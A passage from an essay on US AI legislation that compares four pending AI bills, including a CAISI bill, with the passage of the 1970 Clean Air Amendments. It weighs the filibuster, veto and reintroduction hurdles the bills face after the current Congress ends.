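The CAISI bill has come furthest, but it is the weakest of the four because developers could still refuse to cooperate. In August a tracker of selected AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

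The clean air bill was also easier to write than an AI bill would be. It replaced most of a law that Congress had passed three years earlier, and HEW's scientists had spent years preparing the evidence for national standards. For an AI bill, Congress would have to establish the government's authority over developers for the first time, define which models the bill covers and decide what happens to the states' laws.

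All four proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities may pass something stronger than a Republican Congress would have, but they would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Nixon considered vetoing the Clean Air Amendments, and the votes for them suggest that Congress would have overridden him. If Trump vetoed an AI bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, including many Republicans.
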